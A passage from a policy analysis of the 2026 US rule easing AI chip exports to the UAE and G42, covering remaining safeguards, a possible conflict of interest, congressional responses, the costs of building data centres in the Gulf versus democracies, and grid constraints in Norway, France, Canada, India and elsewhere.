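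| Anyone else | Licence, unless the department adds the buyer to the list | Usual rules, unless the department adds the buyer to the list |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer can import. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

The approval in the first row of the table covers government agencies in general, so it appears to include the police and the intelligence services. Microsoft's 2024 deal reportedly barred G42 from using its chips for surveillance, but an Emirati agency can now apparently buy chips for that purpose itself. Washington has thus made it easier to sell AI hardware to an autocratic government for its own use.

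G42's approval is temporary. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which Sheikh Tahnoun now controls. But the rule does not define "U.S. company". If registering a parent company in Delaware were enough, Tahnoun could meet the deadline without giving up any control.

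### Which safeguards are left?

Several restrictions still apply to approved buyers. G42 would need permission to pass chips to an Emirati company that is not on the list. Covington (2026), another law firm, says exporters still need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or with a parent there, even if its office is in Dubai. On paper, this also prevents G42 from selling its old chips to Chinese buyers in the UAE. Egan, Leiter and colleagues remind exporters that they must check every end user as well as the purchaser (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the country.

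The restrictions on rented computing power are much weaker. According to Covington, a company may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A commercial model like DeepSeek's would not normally meet that test, even if the Chinese military later used it.

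Export licences had filled part of this gap, because the department could require a buyer to limit Chinese customers' remote access as a condition of its licence. Approved buyers no longer need one. Customer checks under the May 2025 agreement may still apply, and American cloud companies have their own reasons to be careful, but neither is a good substitute for a condition the department can enforce. Renting was already a more realistic danger in the Gulf than smuggling, so the new rule has removed the most important safeguard.

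The remaining licence requirement, which covers chips for unlisted Emirati buyers, has an odd legal basis. Covington notes that the requirement relies on part of the diffusion rule, which the administration has never formally repealed.

### How is Saudi Arabia's position different?

Saudi Arabia is still in a group of countries that raise missile concerns, so both Humain and American companies need licences to bring advanced chips into the country. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other state in the Middle East has the UAE's new status. Humain's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips would fit within the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised a year earlier.

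Washington now has more legal control over a new cluster in Riyadh than over one in Abu Dhabi, because it can attach conditions to each Saudi licence. This difference may not last. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that the United States can keep favouring one partner. If Saudi Arabia succeeds, other Gulf states can cite the precedent.

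### What did Washington get in return?

The Commerce Department gave several reasons for the July rule besides the UAE's help in the war with Iran. It called the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. It also said the UAE had over $1 trillion in direct investment in the United States, whereas the White House had put the figure at $35 billion for 2023. The department's figure presumably includes shares, bonds and property, which economists do not normally count as direct investment, so the department greatly overstated the UAE's direct investment.

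The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says the UAE also "reaffirmed" its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. But the UAE had already made that promise in May 2025.

Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, whose criticism in Just Security is the most detailed, write that it is "not clear what the United States got in return". The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. They think American ownership of G42 would give Washington more oversight of the company, but that is still only a promise. Meanwhile, the United States has less information about what happens to the chips and less legal power to intervene. They argue that control over compute is potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets,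 and that the administration has given it away.

A defender could make a good argument for rewarding the Emiratis, since allies do not bargain over every favour and the UAE had come under attack in a war America started. But air defences would also have been a reward, and Washington would have kept its oversight of AI chips.

"Handed away" is a little too strong, because G42's approval expires in April 2027 and the Commerce Department can then set new terms. The law lets the department change the approved list without a public comment period. It could, for example, make American ownership and limits on Chinese customers conditions of renewal. But until then G42 can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, and the department would find it hard to impose new conditions on chips G42 has already imported.

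### Did a crypto investment influence the decision?

Sheikh Tahnoun also has a financial tie to the president's family. On 31 January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that a company he backed had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm the Trump family helped found. The two sides signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. World Liberty confirmed the deal to Fortune, and the two men who signed for the sheikh also held top positions at G42 (Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*).

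Tahnoun reportedly agreed to pay half the money up front, and as much as $187 million of that would have gone to the Trump family (Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*). The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also owns part of the firm. In May 2025, shortly before the chip agreement, Tahnoun's investment company MGX announced it would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

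The White House denies any conflict of interest. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children, and White House counsel David Warrington said Trump takes no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved, and called any link between the investment and the chip decisions "100% false". Trump told reporters that he did not know about the deal and that his sons were handling the business (Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026)).

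The trust is a weak safeguard because the president's children run it, whereas a blind trust normally has an independent trustee. But there is no public evidence that the investment changed a decision, and the timing is a poor fit for a simple exchange of investment for chips. G42 waited ten months after the contract for its first major authorisation, and then got no more chips than Humain, which has no known stake in World Liberty. The July rule did favour the UAE over Saudi Arabia, but by then the UAE had also fought alongside the United States.

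Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen says that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that outsiders cannot know. The conflict of interest matters even if it did not affect the decision, because defenders of Gulf clusters rely on American officials to approve buyers and punish violations. Those officials work for a president whose family has taken money from the head of the company they are supposed to police.

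### What has Congress done about it?

Congress has mostly responded with letters. Days after the 2025 agreement, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and seven other Democratic senators asked for safeguards on human rights and against resale to Russia and China. In June 2026, Senate Democrats accused Trump of letting Emirati money affect national security policy and asked for hearings (IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026)).

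The July rule brought sharper objections. On the day the department announced it, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal (Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*). In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she cited reported warnings from Commerce Department staff about giving the UAE this technology. Two senior House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, complained that the department had offered no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026)). Their complaint is reasonable, because the department praises Emirati export controls in the rule without giving any figures on inspections or violations.

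Three bills would do more than letters can:

- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help investigators find stolen or resold chips, but a chip rented to a Chinese customer would still report that it was in Abu Dhabi.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.
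- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The third bill would address the gap that matters most in the Gulf by letting the Commerce Department restrict rentals. But it would not require restrictions, so a department that had just loosened its rules for the UAE might not impose them there.

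None of the three appears to have become law. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, so members who want tighter chip controls in this year's defence bill have little time left.

The November 2026 elections brought in many Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres (Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Until now, the Democrats who wrote to Lutnick could not force him to answer. If their party has a majority in either chamber from January, its committee chairs there can hold hearings and demand the Commerce Department's records on G42. Changing the law will be harder, because Trump can veto a bill and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

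The elections could also push more computing power abroad. Many voters were angry about electricity prices and data centres near their homes. If the new members make it harder to build in the United States, companies will have more reason to build in Abu Dhabi, even as the same members try to limit chip exports there.

### Would Trump tax data centres built abroad?

On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He wanted them to build in the United States and said that otherwise China would "take all of them". He said he had not yet told his own officials, and he did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start (Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). The threat came weeks after data centres became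 a major issue in the elections (Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*).

Trump's tax threat is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which lets eight American companies bring chips into the UAE without a licence so that they can build there. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), from the trade publication MEED, describes the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

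A new tax would need an act of Congress. The administration might instead charge for export approvals. In August 2025 it let chipmakers sell some less advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. But approved companies in the UAE no longer need export licences, so the administration would first have to reverse part of its own rule.

A tax that applied only to companies that build data centres might fall on Microsoft, which plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, but not on OpenAI, which will only be a tenant in Abu Dhabi. American companies could then avoid the tax by letting Gulf companies own the buildings and chips, which would give the host country more control over the cluster.

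Trump also did not distinguish between democracies and autocracies in his threat. He singled out only one foreign project, a data centre in Finland, and said his administration would not allow it. Finland is a democracy and a NATO member.

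## What does it cost to build outside the Gulf?

Trump's threatened tax would push American companies to build at home. Opponents of Gulf clusters also want them to build at home, though most would accept other democracies too. The cost of either policy depends on how much better the Gulf is as a place to build. The best public estimate suggests that it was only slightly better even before the war with Iran.

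### The Carnegie model

That estimate comes from a financial model that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published in June 2026. They calculated what the same hypothetical 100 MW data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, would be worth in the UAE and nine democracies: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea and Australia.

For each country they estimated taxes, the cost of chips, construction, electricity and staff, and how long the site would take to open. They assumed that the owner would rent out the chips for about $10 an hour at first, keep them busy 70% of the time and replace them every four years. They then added up the cash flows over 12 years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. They discounted future amounts by about 6% a year because money that arrives later is worth less. The total for a site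 in the United States was roughly $10 billion.

The researchers describe their conclusions as tentative. Companies keep much of the relevant data private, and the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their construction times for sites outside the United States. A 100 MW site is also too small to train a frontier model, since the largest data centre was already ten times that size in March.

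They expect similar results at one gigawatt, because most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. They are probably right about costs, but less so about time. Many American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, which works well for a few hundred megawatts but is much harder for a gigawatt. The largest American sites may therefore take longer than modeled.

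### Why speed matters more than cheap energy

Time to power is the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips. In the model, it matters more than any other cost that differs between countries.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
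| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| A hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

Electricity is a smaller expense than many people assume, at less than 5% of revenue in the model and generally less than 10% at American AI data centres. The chips cost far more, and they lose value quickly. A running site can therefore afford expensive power. Each month that a site waits for power, it forgoes nearly $200 million of revenue. By these figures, a company should be willing to pay double for electricity if it can open a year sooner.

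A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the company also buys its chips a year later. The loss is about 5.5% of the site's value, close to the 6% discount rate, because the model in effect moves the whole project back by a year. A company that has already bought its chips would lose more, because they would age in a warehouse. An AI developer might also lose customers to a rival that trained a better AI model in the meantime. The $550 million estimate is therefore probably too low for a company like OpenAI.

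The median time to power is about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. It is 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, where the wait for a grid connection alone can last seven years. Northern Virginia also has waits of up to seven years, so the American figure describes places like Texas, where developers actually build.

The UAE's two-month lead over the United States is too small to rely on. In Epoch AI's data, American projects with their own power supply took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because the data may over-represent unusually fast projects and the queues are getting longer. The adjustment was sensible, but the five months they added are more than the UAE's entire lead. Their figure for the UAE also depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast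 for Stargate UAE, which had not yet opened.

### How large is the UAE's advantage?

Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, or $350 million for 100 MW. The UAE ranked first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. A one-year delay in the United States would put it below Finland, Canada and India, so a site in any of those three must be worth at most about 5.5% less than one in the United States.

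Speed seems to explain only part of the UAE's advantage. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American site $178 million, so a two-month delay should cost roughly $120 million, about a third of the difference. The rest presumably comes from lower taxes and cheaper construction.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compared 100 MW sites in the UAE and the United States and found similar total costs. Buildings cost more in the United States, but energy was cheaper there. The comparison did not account for differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. GovAI suggested that American companies might be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, the business that Emirati investment brings, or a wish to protect themselves against delays at home.

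A 3.5% advantage is also well within the model's margin of error. The model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere, but cloud prices for an older generation of chips varied by up to 10% among most of the ten countries. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so a small price difference could reverse the ranking.

Building in the United States may also become slower. According to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, the share of Americans who oppose a data centre in their own community rose from 49% to 61% in four months this year. The White House has restricted foreign equipment for the power grid, although imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023. If the typical American project took a year longer, the UAE's pre-war advantage would grow from 3.5% to about 9%.

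### What has the war changed?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy left the war out of their main results and modelled it in two separate scenarios. The figures from those scenarios are less certain than the main results because good data on the war's effects were scarce.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computer equipment | 10% | 20% |
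| Yearly cost of war insurance, as a share of the capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In a prolonged war, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth. At least four democracies besides the United States would then be better places to build.

The war has now lasted, with interruptions, longer than the short scenario seems to assume, but construction has held up fairly well. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report from September, says state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their staff. Humain says its Saudi projects are on schedule. If the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi open this month or soon after, the war will have delayed them by much less than a year, if at all.

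The later phases are more likely to suffer. The Straits Times reported that Emirati plans to spread the campus across the country also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how much these measures would cost or how much time they would add.

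A rough calculation suggests that the added cost would be bearable, though a long delay would be worse. Computer equipment makes up 70 to 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. If protection against attack raised the cost of everything else by a fifth, it would add between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion to the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

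Insurance has become much more expensive than either scenario assumes. In April, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that $100 million of war and terrorism cover cost $5 million a year, up from $250,000 before the war (Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). That is 5% of the insured value, five times the rate in the prolonged scenario. At that rate, full cover for a $3.8 billion, 100 MW site would cost $190 million a year. Paying this for 12 years would reduce the site's value before tax by about 16%.

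The April price may have been a peak, and there seems to be no newer public figure for buildings. Shipping insurance gives some idea of the trend. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reports that premiums for the Strait of Hormuz were still near record highs in late June. *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in September insurers were still pricing in a conflict with no clear end. But ships can change their route or wait, so their premiums are only a loose guide to the cost of insuring a data centre.

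Even before the war, a developer could buy at most $3 billion of war insurance for one property, according to Hoffman. That is at most a tenth of the expected cost of Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt, which is $30 billion according to The Straits Times and about $38 billion according to Epoch AI. Most of the risk is therefore uninsured, and in Abu Dhabi G42 probably bears it, backed by the Emirati state.

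The delays and insurance costs have probably cancelled the UAE's small cost advantage over the United States. American companies might still find it cheap to build there, because a government that badly wants a cluster can absorb the extra costs and offer its tenants a good price.

### A break-even example

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. If the model's results scale up, a gigawatt in the United States is worth about $100 billion, and the UAE's pre-war advantage of 3.5% is worth $3.5 billion. Suppose that a cluster in the Gulf could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, about 3% of a year's US GDP. Building elsewhere would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 0.35 percentage points, because 0.35% of $1 trillion is $3.5 billion.

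That chance covers the whole life of the site. Spread over 12 years, it is about 0.03% a year, or one in 3,400. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of avoiding the Gulf, per GW | Break-even chance of a $100 billion loss | Break-even chance of a $1 trillion loss | Break-even chance of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war advantage | $3.5 billion | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.035% |
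| US projects take a year longer | $9 billion | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| No other site is available | about $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Avoiding the Gulf would cost nothing in either war scenario. An American site would be worth $1.7 billion more per gigawatt than a Gulf site after a short war and $7.8 billion more after a prolonged one, so even a tiny security risk would be a reason to build in the United States.

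Smaller losses can also justify avoiding the Gulf if they are likely enough. The earlier comparison between Abu Dhabi and Virginia used a made-up 5% yearly chance that the host's special powers would lead to a theft. At that rate, if each theft did about $8 billion of damage, building elsewhere would be worth $3.5 billion over 12 years. A loss of that size is plausible, since training a frontier model can cost billions.

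The cost of building outside the Gulf should be weighed only against the risk that doing so would remove, which excludes thefts that would have happened in Virginia anyway. Each gigawatt adds to that cost, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the risk of theft hardly grows as a campus expands. Theft is therefore a better argument against putting the first gigawatt in the Gulf than the fifth. Seizure becomes a stronger argument as the campus grows, because the host would gain more computing power.

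The calculation also leaves out some benefits of building in the Gulf. The Emiratis might invest less in American data centres if Washington turned them away. The extra capacity could also help American developers stay ahead of China. If that lead makes a disaster less likely, the reduction has to be subtracted from the risk the cluster adds.

This comparison also omits who would bear each loss. The owner and tenant of a cluster would lose the $3.5 billion, but most of a trillion-dollar loss would fall on other people. A company choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi has little reason to consider the loss to others, so governments cannot assume that the cheapest site for the company is the best one for the public.

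Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. But lower costs justify building in the Gulf only if the added risk is very small, and there may have been no savings since the war. The case for building there is much stronger if American companies cannot find enough power elsewhere. Refusing a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would then mean losing a project worth $100 billion, nearly 30 times the cost of moving it.

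## Which democracies have the power to host frontier clusters?

Refusing to build in the Gulf has serious drawbacks mainly if companies can't find enough power elsewhere, and voters in the United States are making it harder to find. According to AGSI, Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. A separate survey showed opposition rising to 61%, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed and people under 30 the most hostile. AGSI also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centres worldwide.

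Other democracies have a lot of electricity between them. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt of it to one place within a few years.

### What counts as surplus power?

A country has surplus energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), if it exports electricity or leaves some unused over a year. A data centre also needs grid capacity, which is the power it can draw at a particular place from a particular date.

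A one-gigawatt site running at full load all year would use 8.8 TWh. Real sites use somewhat less. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, a commentary in the Norwegian technology paper Digi.no, calculates 6.9 TWh from a developer's own applications. France had net electricity exports of about 90 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, enough on paper for ten such sites.

A country with a yearly electricity surplus can export heavily on windy nights and still run short on a calm winter evening, when the cluster needs as much power as ever. Local power lines also have to carry the load, and the grid has to stay stable if a gigawatt of demand suddenly disconnects.

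Northern Norway has surplus energy, but its grid has no room for a one-gigawatt cluster. Customers north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle, use around 1,500 MW. Others have reserved another 1,150 MW, and 1,100 MW more is in the queue, according to Hamar's *Norge har kraften, men kan ikke si når den er tilgjengelig* (2026). In April the national grid operator, Statnett, paused reservations for large new industrial users there. It explained in a letter to the energy regulator, *Svarbrev NVE om utredninger av forsyningssikkerhet i Nord-Norge* (2026), that strong growth in demand could force it to cut customers' consumption temporarily when there was little wind. Statnett did not know how much customers would cut voluntarily, or at what price.

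Connection queues overstate real demand because developers file speculative and duplicate requests. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay. Reynir Johannesson, who heads Norway's data centre association, says in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that Poland cut its queue by 90% in a few months this year by making applicants pay.

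The table compares the main candidates. The build times for Finland, France, Canada, Australia, India and the United Kingdom are typical times to power and include projects with their own generators. Projects that rely only on the grid often wait longer.

| Country | Spare energy | Leading AI project | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 18 TWh of net exports in 2024 | Narvik: 230 MW under construction | Unclear until a pause on reservations ends | Grid capacity |
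| Sweden | About 34 TWh, falling to 12 TWh by 2030 | Strängnäs: 750 MW planned | Ten years or more where it needs new lines | Shrinking surplus |
| Finland | Roughly balanced over a year | Several sites, mostly below 100 MW so far | 2–3 years | Transmission lines |
| France | About 90 TWh of net exports | Fouju: 1,400 MW planned | 2–3 years, but up to 9 near Paris | Crowded queue |
| Canada | Hydro exports, reduced by drought | Wonder Valley: 7,500 MW planned | 2–3 years | Provincial limits |
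| Australia | Unused solar power at midday | Up to 1,600 MW planned across several sites | 2–3 years | Reliable supply at night |
| India | No dependable surplus | Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam: gigawatt-scale plans | 2–3 years, sometimes far longer | Transmission and land |
| Japan | None | Sakai: about 150 MW planned | Reportedly up to 10 years near Tokyo | Imported fuel, weak links between regions |
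| United Kingdom | None overall, but some wasted wind power | Stargate UK: paused in April | 34 months | Energy prices and grid |

### Norway, Sweden and Finland

Norway looks like an ideal host. It is a NATO member with a cool climate and cheap hydropower. In 2025, OpenAI chose Narvik, in the far north, for its first European Stargate project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The site was to start with 230 MW and perhaps add another 290 MW later.

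The project is now at least a year behind that plan. OpenAI never reached an agreement with the British developer Nscale. In April, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The chips will be available from 2027 (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*), and OpenAI will rent computing power at the site through Microsoft (Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*). By September, the contractor Hent had agreements for three buildings totaling 100 MW, which it expects to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2026).

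The freeze in the north has left Narvik's second stage uncertain. Nscale's Scandinavian head, Stian Jenssen, has said the company's project in Portugal could have gone to Narvik if the power had been available. In August, Nscale won a $45 billion contract, reportedly with Anthropic, for about 460 MW in West Virginia, twice the size of Narvik's first stage (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic*). Despite opposition in the United States, that much power is still easier to find there.

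On 9 November Statnett, Norway's grid operator, paused new reservations of grid capacity for data centres nationwide, until 1 August 2027 at the latest. Data centres can change their consumption very quickly, and many disconnect during grid disturbances. Statnett wants technical rules for this before it accepts more of them. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) reports that 800 MW of data centres are connected, developers have reserved 4,200 MW, 9,100 MW is in the queue, and enquiries cover another 18,000 MW. Norway's record consumption is just over 25,000 MW.

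During the pause, sites with approved technical plans can still connect, and Statnett may accept some small or nearly finished ones. But only 6 of the 24 reservations due before August can go ahead as normal (Sævold (2026), in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*). Statnett has also stopped processing applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid (Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026)). A gigawatt site would almost certainly need a connection at that voltage, the highest in Norway. Nscale's proposed one-gigawatt campus at Hemnes already depended on other developers leaving the queue (Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*).

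Even without the pause, progress would be slow. According to Statnett's *Half year report 2026* (2026), a little over 600 MW of new consumption was connected in the previous 12 months. At that rate, connecting the 4,200 MW that data centres have reserved would take seven years, even if they got all the new connections. The pace may improve, since Statnett added up to 1,200 MW of capacity to existing lines this year, mainly by letting them run hotter. But the Icelandic company atNorth has already given up its reserved power for two projects in eastern Norway because the wait was too long (Sævold (2026), in *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge*).

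A site that already has a power connection is therefore very valuable. In August, Tydal Data Center, in central Norway, signed a 16-year contract worth 55 billion kroner, or nearly $6 billion, with an unnamed "leading American AI laboratory" (Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026)). If that price covers the building and its power connection but not the chips, as is common in such long contracts, the site's capacity is probably very roughly 200 MW.

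Sweden and Finland have more varied power systems, with nuclear, hydro and a lot of wind. But Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026) reports a forecast that the Nordic countries' combined power surplus will fall from about 53 TWh this year to 29 TWh in 2030. That would still run three one-gigawatt sites at full load, if the power were in the right places at the right times. Sweden's share would fall to 12 TWh, enough for only one site.

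The investment firm Brookfield announced a 750 MW campus at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, in 2025, but planned to spread the investment over 10 to 15 years. Finland can build faster because its authorities handle permits in parallel, but the grid is again the difficulty. *Les réseaux peuvent-ils absorber les centres de données de l’IA ?* (Saillofest, 2026) finds that planned data centres in Finland and Denmark would need far more power than their grids can carry at peak. In March, Denmark's grid operator announced its own three-month pause on new connections (DK Havenergi, 2026).

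### France and its Emirati-funded campus

France has the largest exportable electricity surplus in Europe, nearly all of it low-carbon because most French electricity is nuclear. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mention 12 French sites where land permitting is complete, and four near power stations that should allow "almost immediate grid connection". The state-owned utility EDF also plans to turn former fossil-fuel power stations into data centre sites (La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026)). These sites are attractive because they usually still have heavy transmission lines.

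Elsewhere in France, in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, a grid connection takes up to nine years, longer than it takes to get the permits and build the data centre (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*). The region's planning agency partly blames phantom projects in the queue. Nationwide, data centre developers had reserved 5 GW of grid capacity at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 GW by October 2026 (Breizh-Info, 2026, *Centres de donnée Data centers*, drawing on the Shift Project, a French energy think tank). Running 21 GW continuously would take about 184 TWh a year, twice what France exports, so developers will presumably never build much of it.

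The largest French plan is an AI campus at Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. It is expected to cost €50 billion and is funded by Abu Dhabi's MGX, France's state investment bank, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia (TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*). Opponents say its 11 data centres would draw 1,400 MW (GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*). At full load they would use about 12 TWh a year, equal to 14% of France's net electricity exports. The developers originally hoped to open the first part in 2028. As of June they were still holding meetings to inform residents, and the regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary".

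At Fouju, Gulf money would help fund a cluster in a democracy. Sheikh Tahnoun would co-invest through MGX, which he chairs, but the police, courts and customs officers would be French. He could not use the police to lock out a tenant or forbid a technician to report a break-in.

Still, MGX would have more influence at Fouju than it has as a small shareholder in Anthropic. An investor in the campus may have a say in who gets the maintenance and security contracts and which tenants get space. France can restrict this through contracts and its screening of foreign investment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see the venture as an example of what middle powers do when Washington offers them no coalition, and warn that such deals can be unequal and tie democracies to states that don't share their principles. Their worry about influence is reasonable, but Fouju would be a much safer place than Abu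 Dhabi to keep model weights. The venture also weakens one argument for building in the Gulf, because if Emirati money can pay for 1.4 GW in France, companies don't have to build in the Emirates to get that money.

### Canada and Australia

Canada gets about 60% of its electricity from hydropower. In wet years its net exports to the United States are well over 40 TWh, but drought has reduced them since 2023. The provinces with the most hydropower also ration it. Quebec's government must approve any new connection above 5 MW, and in 2025 British Columbia decided to offer AI projects 300 MW every two years.

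Alberta is more eager to host clusters and has plenty of gas, but its grid operator limited large new connections to 1,200 MW until 2028. Developers therefore have a strong reason to bring their own generators. The biggest plan, Wonder Valley, would eventually generate 7.5 GW from gas on site, 50% more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus would use. However, the investors announced it before they had customers for anything close to that much power.

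Australian solar farms often have to switch off at midday because nobody can use their output and the country has no cables to export it. A cluster could use that power for part of the day, but would need batteries, wind or gas for the rest. CNAS recommends Australia as a host because it belongs to AUKUS, a security pact with the United States and Britain. As of June, no major AI cluster was publicly known to be operating in Australia. The Australian company Firmus has announced plans for up to 1.6 GW by 2028, which would mean growing from almost nothing to a frontier-scale builder in about three years.

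### India, Japan and the United Kingdom

India generated about 1,900 TWh in 2023, more than twice the combined output of the Gulf countries. Nearly all of it was already in use, and most of it came from coal. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, has started a gigawatt-scale data center campus at Jamnagar, and Google is investing $15 billion in another at Visakhapatnam. The government has also introduced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers worldwide.

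Delays are a bigger problem for India than taxes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an estimate that a typical transmission line between states takes 30 to 36 months to build, not counting land disputes, which often add years. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land. If Indian projects opened a year sooner, the researchers' model would rank India second only to the UAE as a place to build.

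Japan is probably the weakest candidate on energy. It imports most of its fuel, and its eastern and western grids run at different frequencies, so only limited amounts of power can move between them. Japan is restarting nuclear reactors that closed after Fukushima, which is helping. SoftBank plans about 150 MW for its main project, in a former display factory at Sakai, near Osaka. Re-using a factory's power connection avoids most of the wait for a new one, but few factories are that big.

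In 2024 the United Kingdom imported about 33 TWh more electricity than it exported. It also paid wind farms, mostly in Scotland, not to generate roughly 8 TWh because the lines to England were full. That is almost enough to run a one-gigawatt cluster for a year, but the power is available only when the wind is blowing. Scotland also has shorter waits for a grid connection, at about three years, compared with five or more in the rest of the country.

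OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April, citing high energy costs and regulation (Quartz (2026)). It had planned to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps grow to 31,000, so even the full project would have been well under a tenth the size of Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt. The British government hopes its AI Growth Zones, which offer cheaper electricity and faster planning approval, will cut the wait for some grid connections by up to five years.

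### Would their voters and industries accept them?

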